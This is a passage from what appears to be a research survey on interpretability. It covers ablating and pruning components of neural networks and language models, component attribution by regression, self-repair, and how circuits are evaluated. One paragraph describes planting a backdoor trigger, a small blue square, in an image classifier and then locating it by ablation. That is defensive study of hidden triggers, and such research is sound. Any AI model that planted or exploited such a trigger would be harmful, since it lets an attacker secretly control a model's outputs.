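If F₂ were linear, the last term would split into F₂(x) + F₂(F₁(x)). The output would then be a sum over four paths, which pass through neither block, F₁ only, F₂ only, or both. A network of n blocks would have 2ⁿ paths, most of which pass through about half of the blocks. Removing one block would delete only the half of the paths that pass through it. Without the running total, a two-block network has only one path, F₂(F₁(x)), and removing either block breaks that path.

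Real blocks are nonlinear, though, so the paths are not separate networks whose outputs add up. If F₂ is a ReLU, x is 1 and F₁(x) is −2, the network computes F₂(−1) = 0, while the two separate paths through F₂ would give F₂(1) + F₂(−2) = 1. The paths are also less varied than their number suggests, because they all share the same n blocks. Removing 4 of 32 blocks leaves only one path in sixteen, and whether that is harmless depends on which paths contribute most to the output.

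In *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*, Olson, Wyner and Berk (2018) looked for an ensemble inside trained networks without residual connections. They divided the final layer's weights among several sub-networks so that the sub-networks' logits add up to the full network's logit. Each sub-network could use only a random half of the units in the last hidden layer and had to classify every training example correctly. They used a linear program, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints, to search for weights that met these conditions.

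In one example, a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units learned to separate points inside a circle from points outside it, with some of the labels deliberately wrong. It classified 85 per cent of new points correctly. The search split it into eight sub-networks with accuracies between 79 and 82 per cent, whose errors had an average correlation of 60 per cent. The full network was more accurate than any of the sub-networks, as expected when an ensemble's members make partly different mistakes. But on some of the real datasets that Olson and colleagues tried, the best sub-network was more accurate than the full network.

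This shows that the last layer of such a network can be highly redundant. It is weaker evidence about random masks, because only the last layer was divided and the linear program could give the kept units new weights. A random half of the units with their original weights might do much worse. In several experiments on networks with few hidden layers, the search found no solution.

### Removing layers from language models

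Removing whole layers from a transformer directly tests whether the remaining layers can reproduce the full network's behaviour. Removing a layer means setting its update to the residual stream to zero, as in *TELL-TALE* (2025). Researchers mostly do this to make models smaller and faster, and they usually measure the damage by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

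Many layers can be removed individually with little effect. Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, removed layers one at a time from LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers and a perplexity of 5.47. For 21 of the 31 layers they tested, the perplexity rose by less than 0.5, but the first layer was indispensable.

Removing several layers at random has far less predictable effects. Basu and colleagues removed 4 of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B at random, three times. The intact model has a perplexity of about 6.3. The three sub-networks had perplexities of 8.7, about 14 (inferred from the mean of 52.5) and 134.7. Choosing the layers by a criterion gave 8.2 at best. On four tests of everyday reasoning, the random sub-networks averaged 40.7 per cent, against 72.1 per cent for the best chosen one. Three draws are very few, but two moderate increases in perplexity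 and one very large one are what one would expect if a few layers are critical and random removal sometimes includes one of them.

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, provide much stronger evidence for this explanation, because they didn't have to sample. They divided four language models into groups of two adjacent layers, which left few enough combinations to test every subset up to a certain size. Including a finer test on one of the models, they tested about 53,000 sub-networks. They call a group critical if removing it alone more than doubles the perplexity. They found 3 critical groups out of 16 in Llama-3.1-8B, 5 out of 17 in Gemma-3-4B, 4 out of 14 in Qwen3-1.7B and 3 out of 20 in Qwen3-14B. These groups were usually near the start of the model.

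Given these counts, a random mask that removes 4 of the 16 groups in Llama-3.1-8B has a 61 per cent chance of removing at least one critical group. For 4 of the 14 groups in Qwen3-1.7B, the chance is 79 per cent. Layers are thus closer to the example with one dominant unit than to the interchangeable units of mean-field theory. This is unsurprising because the theory relies on a very large number of units side by side, while a model has only a few dozen layers, each of which works on the results of those before it.

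Careful selection avoids the worst results but does not recover the full model's performance. Removing a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers (4 groups) raised its perplexity from 13.7 to 33.6, even with the best choice of groups. Su and colleagues reduced this to 22.2 by replacing the removed layers with a fitted linear map and choosing which layers to remove with that replacement in mind, but the resulting model is no longer purely a sub-network of the original.

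A model's abilities can also change greatly with little change in its perplexity. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, the middle layers that mattered least for perplexity on Wikipedia text mattered a great deal for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects. Sub-networks chosen to keep perplexity low scored between 24 and 28 per cent, about the same as guessing among four options. When a quarter of the layers were removed from the deeper part of the models instead, they still scored 67.1 and 68.4 per cent. All of these sub-networks included the linear repair.

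Tasks that require a model to write out an answer seem even more fragile. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed one layer at a time from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing some layers made little difference, but removing others sharply reduced the models' ability to solve school mathematics problems and write programs. The position of these important layers varied with the model and the task.

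*TELL-TALE* reports that removing selected layers can preserve or even raise accuracy, and that for many tasks an answer read from an intermediate layer was more accurate than one from the final layer. This is useful for making smaller models, but when a sub-network answers correctly and the full model does not, the sub-network's answer is a wrong prediction of the full model's.

### Lottery tickets and random sub-networks

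Selected and random sub-networks support very different conclusions, but the lottery ticket hypothesis (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) is sometimes taken as evidence for both. It holds that a large network contains small sub-networks, called winning tickets, that can match the full network's accuracy when trained on their own from their initial weights. The hypothesis is about what a sub-network can learn, so a winning ticket need not behave like the trained full network on any particular input.

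It also claims only that such sub-networks exist. A network of 300 components has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sub-networks. If one in 10²⁰ of them were a winning ticket, there would be about 2 × 10⁷⁰ winning tickets, yet a random sample of a million sub-networks would almost certainly contain none.

In *TwIST*, Menezes, Su and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that a network can be trained so that the vast majority of its random sub-networks perform well without further training. They call this the "golden lottery ticket hypothesis". Their method resembles dropout applied to larger parts of the network. It divides the attention heads and the MLP units of each layer into 12 blocks each, and several processors train different random sub-networks at the same time. After every 15 batches, the method merges the sub-networks into the full model, averaging the weights that several of them share, and draws new ones.

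Menezes and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers, on Wikipedia text. They compared random sub-networks of the resulting models with random sub-networks of a normally fine-tuned one, and with SparseGPT, which removes selected individual weights from the normal model and adjusts the others to compensate. The perplexities below are for reducing both attention and MLP layers.

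| Share kept | Random, normal training | Random, TwIST training | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/12 | 54.19 | 19.67 | 16.60 |
| 6/12 | 176.71 | 21.32 | 19.11 |
| 4/12 | 974.31 | 23.14 | 31.64 |
| 3/12 | 2,587.42 | 24.86 | 58.16 |

Random sub-networks of the normally trained model fail badly even with two thirds of the blocks (8/12), but after TwIST training they remain usable with a quarter (3/12). When the researchers reduced only the attention layers, the loss also varied much less from one random sub-network to the next, so a single sample predicts the others better. In the results of Menezes and colleagues, SparseGPT is still ahead at 6/12 and falls behind only at 4/12, although they claim an advantage over all competing methods from 6/12 downwards.

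The masks were random only in the middle layers. The first two and last two layers always stayed whole, because reducing them is known to cause severe drops in performance. This is consistent with the critical layers that Su and colleagues found. The robustness also depends on the masks used in training. In the test on attention layers, a model trained with 10 of 12 blocks had a perplexity of about 60 when only 4 were left, compared with about 18 for a model trained with 4. Training with 6 blocks gave the most even results across sizes.

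Menezes and colleagues could not afford to test models with billions of parameters. They measured how well the sub-networks predict text, but not how often the sub-networks agree with the full model on the same input. The column for normal training is the relevant one for studying an existing model, and it shows that random sub-networks are poor substitutes for the whole.

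## Can randomly ablated copies predict the effect of other ablations?

Random sub-networks of a normally trained model are poor substitutes for the whole, but they can help predict the effect of other ablations. Each ablated run provides an example of the model's output when a particular set of components is missing. One can fit a formula to enough of these examples to estimate the output for untried sets, including sets chosen to change the model's behaviour in a particular way.

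### Regression on random ablations

Shah and colleagues call their version of this method component attribution via regression (COAR). A component attribution gives each component a score. The sum of the kept components' scores, plus a constant, estimates the model's output after an ablation. COAR calculates the scores separately for each example, such as a photograph, in the following steps.

1. Choose a number that measures the output. For classifiers this is the correct-class margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. It is positive when the network classifies the example correctly.
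2. Draw a random subset C′ that contains a fixed share of the components, set their weights to zero, run the network on the example z, and record the margin f(z, C′).
3. Repeat step 2 many times, with a new subset each time.
4. Find the constant b and the scores w₁, …, w_N that minimise the sum of the squared errors in the approximation

 f(z, C′) ≈ b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_N m_N

 where m is the mask, so each entry is 0 for a component in C′ and 1 for any other.
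5. Draw new random subsets, ablate them, and compare the actual margins with the estimates.

Step 4 is ordinary linear regression with masks as inputs. It gives each component a fixed effect regardless of which others are ablated, although components in a network interact in highly nonlinear ways. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious reason to expect such a simple formula to work, so the evidence for it has to come from the tests in step 5.

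Because step 2 keeps a fixed share of the components, every mask keeps the same number, K. Adding 1 to every score and subtracting K from b therefore leaves the estimates for all masks of this size unchanged, but raises the estimate for the full network by N − K. These tests cannot detect that change. The ablated runs alone show which components matter more than others on this example, but they do not determine the full network's output. Adding one run of the full network to the data, or using masks of different sizes, would solve this problem.

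### How much the scores explain

Shah and colleagues measure accuracy by the correlation between actual and estimated margins over new random subsets, averaged over many examples. In the table below, the new subsets are the same size as those used to fit the scores.

| Model | Data | Components | Ablations per example | Share removed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 2,306 | 50,000 | 10% | 0.74 |
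| ResNet-50 | ImageNet photographs | 22,720 | 100,000 | 5% | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | short synthetic stories | 64,512 | 200,000 | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| Phi-2 | yes-or-no questions about a passage | 55,552 | 100,000 | 2.5% | 0.66 |

An alternative is to remove one component at a time and add up the effects, but on ResNet-50 this gave a correlation of only 0.34. It needs about 22,700 runs per image, fewer than COAR's 100,000, but COAR was still more accurate when Shah and colleagues cut its ablations to a fifth. Each test mask for ResNet-50 removes 1,136 filters at once, and the effect of removing one filter from an intact network is apparently a poor predictor of its effect when so many others are missing. On the ImageNet vision transformer, COAR used 200,000 ablations per image and was also more accurate than single ablations and three gradient-based methods.

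A correlation of 0.65 means that a linear prediction accounts for only 42 per cent of the variance among ablated networks, because that share is the square of the correlation. Some of the rest is probably sampling noise in the scores, since using a fifth as many ablations lowered the correlation for ResNet-18 from 0.70 to 0.65. Correlation also ignores errors that are the same for every mask, so an estimate could correlate perfectly with the true margin and still have the wrong sign.

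Accuracy declines slowly as the share of parts removed in testing rises above the share removed in fitting. The ResNet-18 scores, fitted with 10 per cent of the filters removed, had a correlation of 0.70 with 12.5 per cent removed and 0.68 with 15 per cent. For GPT-2, the correlation was 0.89 with 1 per cent removed and 0.83 with 5 per cent.

Shah and colleagues also obtained correlations between 0.6 and 0.8 on CIFAR-10 images corrupted in six different ways. They fitted new scores to the corrupted images, so this result shows that the method works on unfamiliar inputs, but not that scores fitted to familiar inputs would work on them too.

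The amount of computation required is a serious obstacle for large models. Each ablation requires a separate forward pass (one run of the network) for every example. The 500 questions for Phi-2 took 50 million forward passes, even after Shah and colleagues had reduced the number of components by grouping the weights into blocks of ten rows. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, 100,000 ablations would mean processing 100 million tokens to explain a single output. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) also notes that intervening on components can take an infeasible amount of computation, and that gradient-based methods, which need less, can be unreliable.

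### Editing a network with the scores

The scores can also help find an ablation with a desired effect. Shah and colleagues fit scores to a few target examples, on which they want to change the output, and a few reference examples, on which they want to keep it. For each component, they subtract its average score on the reference examples from its average score on the target examples, then divide by the standard error of that difference. To raise the margin on the target examples, they ablate the components with the most negative ratios.

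Removing 8 of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters in this way reduced its accuracy on photographs of chain-link fences from 66 to 20 per cent but preserved its overall accuracy. In a classifier of land birds and waterbirds, removing 210 filters raised accuracy on the group it handled worst, waterbirds photographed on land, from 64 to 83 per cent. A similar edit to a classifier of hair colour raised accuracy on the worst group from 47 to 85 per cent but lowered accuracy on the whole test set by 5 per cent.

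In another experiment, Shah and colleagues edited CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP can mistake a household object for a taxi if the object has the word "taxi" attached to it. They used images with digitally added words to choose 300 components to edit. The edit raised accuracy on other such images from 51 to 89 per cent, and on photographs with real written labels from 54 to 86 per cent.

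These results are better than one might expect from scores that leave so much variance unexplained. Editing only requires the scores to identify a few components with unusually large effects, and averaging over several examples removes some of the noise. In several of the experiments, Shah and colleagues also used validation data to choose how many components to ablate.

The most relevant experiment for safety concerns a backdoor, a hidden association that lets an attacker control a model's output with a chosen signal. Shah and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after adding a small blue square to half of the aeroplane photographs. The network learned to associate the square with aeroplanes. Its accuracy was 89 per cent on ordinary test images but 37 per cent when the images contained the square. Ablating 25 filters, about 1 per cent of the total, raised accuracy on images with the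 square to 84 per cent and changed accuracy on ordinary images by no more than 1 percentage point.

Shah and colleagues found these filters using ten pairs of images, each pair showing the same picture with and without the square. Making these pairs required knowing about the square. Ablations on ordinary images would probably not have singled out the 25 filters, since removing all of them hardly affected accuracy on those images. Ablations on the sofa photograph likewise failed to reveal the grass detector D in the cat classifier from the first section. The experiment therefore shows that component scores can locate a known backdoor, but does not show whether they can reveal an unknown one.

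### Two redundant components

Adding up components' scores can give wrong predictions, as a simpler version of the cat classifier's two ear detectors shows. Suppose a network has only two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. Removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so single ablations give both a score of 0. Linear regression over all four masks gives each a score of 0.5 and a constant of 0.25.

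| Components kept | True output | Estimate from single ablations | Estimate from regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B only | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| neither | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The single ablations predict the output correctly for three masks and are completely wrong on the fourth. The regression shows that the components matter, but each of its estimates is off by 0.25, including the one for the intact network. Its estimates still have a correlation of 0.82 with the true outputs, which is higher than COAR achieved on either ResNet.

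The correct formula for the output is m_A + m_B − m_A m_B. The last term is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one component depends on whether the other is present. We can measure it by subtracting the output with each component alone from the output with both, then adding the output with neither, which gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) applies the same calculation to pairs of inputs to a robot-control model, and interprets a negative value as a sign of redundancy or suppression and a positive value as a sign that the inputs complement each other.

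When components interact, their scores depend on how the investigator draws the masks. If each component is kept independently with probability p, A's score is the average output when A is present minus the average output when it is absent. In this network that score is 1 − p, because A matters only when B is missing. With p = 0.9, each component scores 0.1 and the regression's constant is 0.81. The regression therefore predicts 1.01 for the intact network, close to the true value of 1, but 0.81 when both components are removed, where the true value is 0. Only one mask in a hundred removes both, so that case has little weight in the regression.

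Two measures from game theory fix the weights of the masks in advance, so they don't require a choice of p. The Banzhaf value of a component is the average change in the output when it joins a random set of the other components, with all sets equally likely. It equals the regression score at p = 0.5. The Shapley value is the average change in the output when the component joins as all the components are added one at a time, with all orders equally likely.

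For the two redundant components, both measures give 0.5. With three redundant components, a component changes the output only if it joins before the other two, so its Shapley value is 1/3. Its Banzhaf value is 1/4, because only one of the four subsets of the other two is empty. Shapley values always add up to the difference in output between the full network and the network with every component ablated, which is 1 here, while the Banzhaf values add up to 3/4. The measures are closely related, because averaging the regression scores over all values of p between 0 and 1 gives the Shapley value. Here the score is (1 − p)², which averages to 1/3.

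Zhang and colleagues list a Shapley method for neurons but no Banzhaf method for network components, although a Banzhaf method exists for training data. COAR comes close to a Banzhaf method for components, but its masks keep 90 or 95 per cent of the components instead of half. Keeping most of them is sensible for predicting small ablations, because removing 15 per cent of a ResNet's filters already lowers its accuracy considerably. Shapley values also give weight to sub-networks that keep only a small fraction of their components and may no longer work.

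### Interactions in language models

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured interactions among the attention heads of language models. One of their tasks gives the model a sentence that names two people and repeats one of the names, and the model should continue with the other name. They measured success as the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. They ablated a head by replacing its output with its output on a similar sentence that has no repeated name.

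GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and earlier research had identified 26 of them as the circuit for this task. Ablating those 26 lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. If the effects were additive, ablating all 144 would lower it by 6.19. It fell by 3.68, less than when the 26 heads alone were ablated. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

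A single head's measured importance also depends on the rest of the model. Ablating one head, L9H9, in an otherwise normal run lowered the logit difference by 0.29. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead ran the model on the altered sentence and restored only this head's normal output, the difference rose by 2.58. Likewise, with the two redundant components, removing A from the intact pair changes nothing, but adding it to the empty network raises the output by 1. In GPT-2 medium, the rank correlation between the two measures of head importance was only 0.15.

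Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of a joint ablation equals the sum of the single effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more components. For 26 heads that is about 67 million interactions. Pairwise interactions alone would add 2.7 million terms to the formula for ResNet-18, far more than the 50,000 ablations could determine without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues suggest replacing the linear formula with decision trees or other nonlinear models, but leave this to future work.

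Interactions are sometimes small. On a grammar task where the two sentences differed in a single word, the two rankings of heads in GPT-2 small had a correlation of 0.996. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain this with an upper bound for smooth functions. The interaction between a component and the rest of the model is at most the size of the change in the component, times the size of the change in the rest, times the curvature of the function that later layers compute, so it is zero if that function is linear.

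The same reasoning could explain one of COAR's better results. When Shah and colleagues halved the activations of the selected components in ResNet-18 instead of setting their weights to zero, the correlation stayed above 0.75 for most shares of selected components between 1 and 40 per cent. Halving every change roughly halves each component's effect but reduces the interaction between two components to about a quarter, so the output becomes closer to a sum of individual effects. The resulting scores also predicted the effects of setting components to zero.

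Scores that take less compute have been tested on somewhat larger models. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) computes interaction scores for Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To check the scores, it blocks a component's output from reaching either the later attention heads or the later MLP layers. Within each layer, the scores' correlation with the resulting rise in perplexity was between 0.72 and 0.96. These tests cut off one component at a time, though, so they do not show whether the scores predict the effect of removing many components at once. Vaidyanathan and colleagues consider it intractable to account for all interactions exactly in current models.

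### Ablation is not removal

All these results depend on the value that replaces a component's output, because the later layers still take that value as input. Shah and colleagues state that ablation shifts the network's activations away from their usual distribution rather than removing the component, and that COAR predicts the effect of this shift.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state. If a component's output is usually near 5, setting it to 0 sends a highly unusual signal. Replacing the output with its average gives a more typical value, but it may be one that no real input produces. Replacing it with the component's output on another input (resample ablation) gives a realistic value, but that value contains information about the other input and may be inconsistent with what the rest of the network is computing.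 Another option is to use the constant that least harms the model's performance.

These choices can lead to different conclusions about the same components. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared setting the parts of a circuit to zero with transferring their activations from one input to another, and found that the effects differed substantially in all five cases. The paper treats these as different operations rather than two estimates of the same quantity.

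Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a common scale for these interventions. They use pairs of statements that are identical except that one is true and the other false. On their scale, a dose of +1 leaves a neuron at its normal activation, −1 gives it the activation it has on the partner statement, and 0 puts it halfway between. If m is the midpoint and Δ is the partner's activation minus the normal one, replacing the activation with a value v amounts to a dose of

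λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement is a dose of 2 × (2 − 0)/(−2) = −2, which goes beyond the partner's value and signals "false" more strongly than the false statement does. On the false statement, the same zero is a dose of +2, which exaggerates the neuron's normal signal instead of removing it. Setting the neuron to zero is therefore a different experiment on each statement. Setting it to its average value has a similar problem, because the dose is close to 0 across the dataset but not necessarily for an individual pair.

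### Self-repair

Later layers may also complicate prediction by compensating for an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the predicted token. Some MLP layers that normally lowered that token's score also lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, so networks can develop such backups even if training never removes any of their parts.

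Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary text across several model families. They calculated each head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components. If nothing else responded, ablating the head would lower the logit by this amount. Self-repair is the difference between this amount and the actual fall, so if the direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

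Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers, but it was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, it could be nearly absent on one token and larger than the original effect on another, so ablating the head improved the prediction. Some heads with considerable direct effects showed no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit after ablation.

Part of this compensation comes from normalisation rather than from backup components. Before a language model calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so dividing by this measure amplifies everything that remains. For example, suppose the correct token's logit is 10 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If the ablation amplifies the remaining 9.5 by 2 per cent, the logit falls to 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5.

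Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30 per cent of the self-repair of direct effects. The strength of normalisation's effect depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, amplification occurred 91 per cent of the time with resample ablation, 99 per cent with mean ablation and always with zero ablation.

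COAR runs each ablated network to the end, so the margins it records include any self-repair, and self-repair does not by itself bias its predictions. It does affect what the scores mean, because a component that is important in the intact network can still receive a low score if another component compensates when it is missing. If an ablation removes both, the sum of their scores underestimates the damage, as it does for the two redundant components when p is 0.9.

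Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does, and that nothing switches on after an ablation. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they identified one or two core neurons responsible for slightly more than half of the model's ability to tell true statements from false ones. They then varied the dose λ on these neurons and measured how much a later component contributed to the correct answer. Between −1 and +1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

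contribution = constant + γλ

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope γ that differed reliably from zero. In 52 of these, the slope was negative, which makes them counterweights to the core neurons' signal. For example, a counterweight with a constant of 0 and a slope of −1 subtracts 1 from the margin in the normal model and nothing at a dose of 0. Removing the core signal therefore appears to trigger a gain of 1, although the counterweight follows the same rule throughout.

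If this account is right, self-repair is an interaction between two components. The later component's contribution includes γ times the core neuron's dose, so the output contains a product of the two, which a sum of separate scores leaves out. The evidence is narrow, because it comes mainly from one true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues selected the components for their connection to words about truth. They attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they examined to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but they measured different components on a different task. The straight line also fails for doses well below −1, where the response levels off, and setting a neuron to zero can produce such a dose.

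## Can a small selected circuit stand in for the whole model?

Circuit researchers use component scores more drastically than Shah and colleagues do, keeping only the highest-scoring parts and ablating all the others. If the remaining sub-network still performs a particular task, it might stand in for the full model on that task and would be much easier to study.

### How researchers find a circuit

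The best-known circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), the name-completion task from the previous section. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", and the right continuation is "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues found the circuit by hand in GPT-2 small and published it in 2023.

Automated searches treat the model as a graph whose nodes are usually attention heads and whole MLP layers. An edge connects two nodes if the later one receives the earlier one's output through the residual stream. A typical search has five steps.

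1. Write prompts for the task, and pair each one with a corrupted prompt that lacks the crucial information. For IOI, the corrupted prompt has three different names.
2. Choose a number that measures the behaviour, such as the logit difference between the right and wrong names.
3. Score each component or edge by activation patching. This means running the model on both prompts, then running it again on the original prompt with one activation replaced by its value from the corrupted run. The score is the resulting change in the measure, averaged over many prompts.
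4. Keep the components or edges with the largest scores.
5. Ablate everything else and measure how much of the behaviour survives.

The last step is to measure the circuit's faithfulness. For IOI, faithfulness is the logit difference with only the circuit intact, as a percentage of the full model's. Wang and colleagues obtained 87 per cent.

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component and prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates the result faster by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the measure responds to a very small change in that activation. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026), EAP can score all components with two forward passes and one backward pass to compute the gradients.

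The approximation can fail when the response is nonlinear. Suppose a component's activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and later layers cap its contribution at 1. Patching lowers the output by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives a score of 0. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Here the gradient is 1 between 0 and 1 and zero between 1 and 3, so the average is 1/3 and the estimated effect is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which matches the effect of patching.

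### What a faithfulness score measures

A low faithfulness score shows that the selected parts are not enough, but only under the ablation used in the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the IOI circuit with small changes to the procedure. Ablating individual edges instead of whole nodes gave much higher scores. In the version that best matched the original hypothesis, the median score was well above 100 per cent, so the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Replacing activations with values from another prompt instead of averages lowered the scores, as did ablating at every token position.

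Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75/2.05, or 85 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 500 per cent, which average 288 per cent.

Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. Wu and colleagues argue that these extreme scores are mostly harmless. They occur when the full model's own logit or probability difference is close to zero, as on the second prompt above, and the absolute gap between circuit and model tends to be smaller on those prompts. This explains the outliers, but not why the median changes with the ablation method.

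A toy example from Miller and colleagues shows why no single ablation method is right for every purpose. They used tiny transformers compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit should also be known. In one of them, a particular edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing the edge's activation with its value from another input changes nothing, so by that test the edge does not belong in the circuit. Setting the activation to zero removes the position information, so by that test the edge is essential. Similarly, in the IOI task, replacing activations with their averages preserves whatever the prompts have in common, including the cue that a name should come next, so a circuit tested this way only has to choose the name.

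Faithfulness can also be a poor guide for choosing between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four automated methods 30 times per task, each time with 100 prompts, and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. Some circuits with better faithfulness scores performed worse on held-out prompts.

### Random circuits and random inputs

Removing any large set of components does some damage, so researchers compare a circuit with random sets of the same size. *MechRL* (2026) replaces the circuit with a random subgraph, which should be unfaithful. If the random subgraph is also faithful, only the number of parts in the circuit matters. This test is easy to pass, however, because random sub-networks of normally trained models usually perform badly. Passing it also reveals little about what the selected parts do.

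In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, that mattered for two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's margin for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect, so the selected neurons passed the usual test. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model relied on a roughly constant signal from these neurons, and there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. Yavuz tested only 20 questions, but he found the same pattern on the ten he had set aside.

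Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a stricter test that also uses activations from other inputs. It starts with a hypothesis about what each component contributes, which implies that some inputs are equivalent for that component. Researchers then replace the component's activation with its value on a random equivalent input. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain attention head registers only whether the repeated name came first or second. Its output on the prompt about John and Mary could then be replaced with its output on any prompt that repeats the first name, such as one about Tom and Anna in which Tom appears twice. If the head actually passes on the name John, the swap removes this information and will probably reduce the logit difference. Researchers make such swaps throughout the model many times and average the results.

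A clear drop in performance refutes the hypothesis, but the absence of a drop is weaker evidence, because errors can cancel out and a vague hypothesis allows few swaps. A hypothesis that allows no swaps always passes. The method also requires a lot of computation because it treats every path from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues note that this is often intractable, since the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

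### Consistency and specificity

A circuit might pass all these tests on average and still reveal little about how the model performs a particular task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani therefore tested two further properties. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same parts matter across examples of the task, and specific if those parts matter more for this task than for others.

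The experiments covered five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. Each example's circuit consisted of the top-scoring 10 per cent of nodes, and the task circuit consisted of the nodes that appeared in at least half of the task's 1,000 example circuits. The nodes were attention heads and MLP blocks in one version (234 to 1,188 per model) and single MLP neurons in the other (229,376 to 350,208). Both versions were repeated with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient in the score with a relevance signal passed back through the layers.

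Li and Subramani measured consistency as the share of each individual circuit that belonged to the task circuit. They measured specificity by setting a task's own circuit to zero, recording the fall in accuracy on 200 new examples, and subtracting the average fall from zeroing the other five tasks' circuits. A difference of zero means that a task's own circuit matters no more to that task than the other tasks' circuits do on average.

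| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of an individual circuit found in the task circuit (median)** | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| **Extra fall in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit (percentage points)** | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but hardly specific, while neuron circuits are fairly specific but very inconsistent. Ablating with averages instead of zeros did not change these conclusions. In one model, Li and Subramani also tried circuits of sparse autoencoder features, which are activation patterns learned so that only a few are active at a time. These circuits behaved much like neuron circuits.

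Circuits made of larger components lack specificity partly because there are few MLP blocks to choose from. One of the Gemma models has 234 components, of which only 26 are MLP blocks. Its circuits each contain about 23 components, and the EAP-IG task circuits of the Gemma models consist almost entirely of MLP blocks, so circuits for different tasks are bound to overlap. In one Llama model, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. These shared components probably do general work that every task requires.

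When Li and Subramani ablated only the components in one task's circuit but not in another's, performance on other tasks generally fell about as much as on the task itself, so these components were usually not task-specific. The exception was addition, where accuracy fell by 95 per cent on addition itself and by 25 per cent on the other tasks.

They also compared each task circuit with random sets of the same size and mix of components. Ablating the task circuit did clearly more damage than ablating the random sets on most tasks, but not on Boolean logic. Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI did not change accuracy, possibly because that task relies mostly on attention heads, as it does in GPT-2 small.

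The scoring method had a surprisingly large effect on which components a circuit included. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 when compared by heads and MLP blocks, where 1 means identical. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. A circuit's components could therefore be better evidence of the scoring method than of the task.

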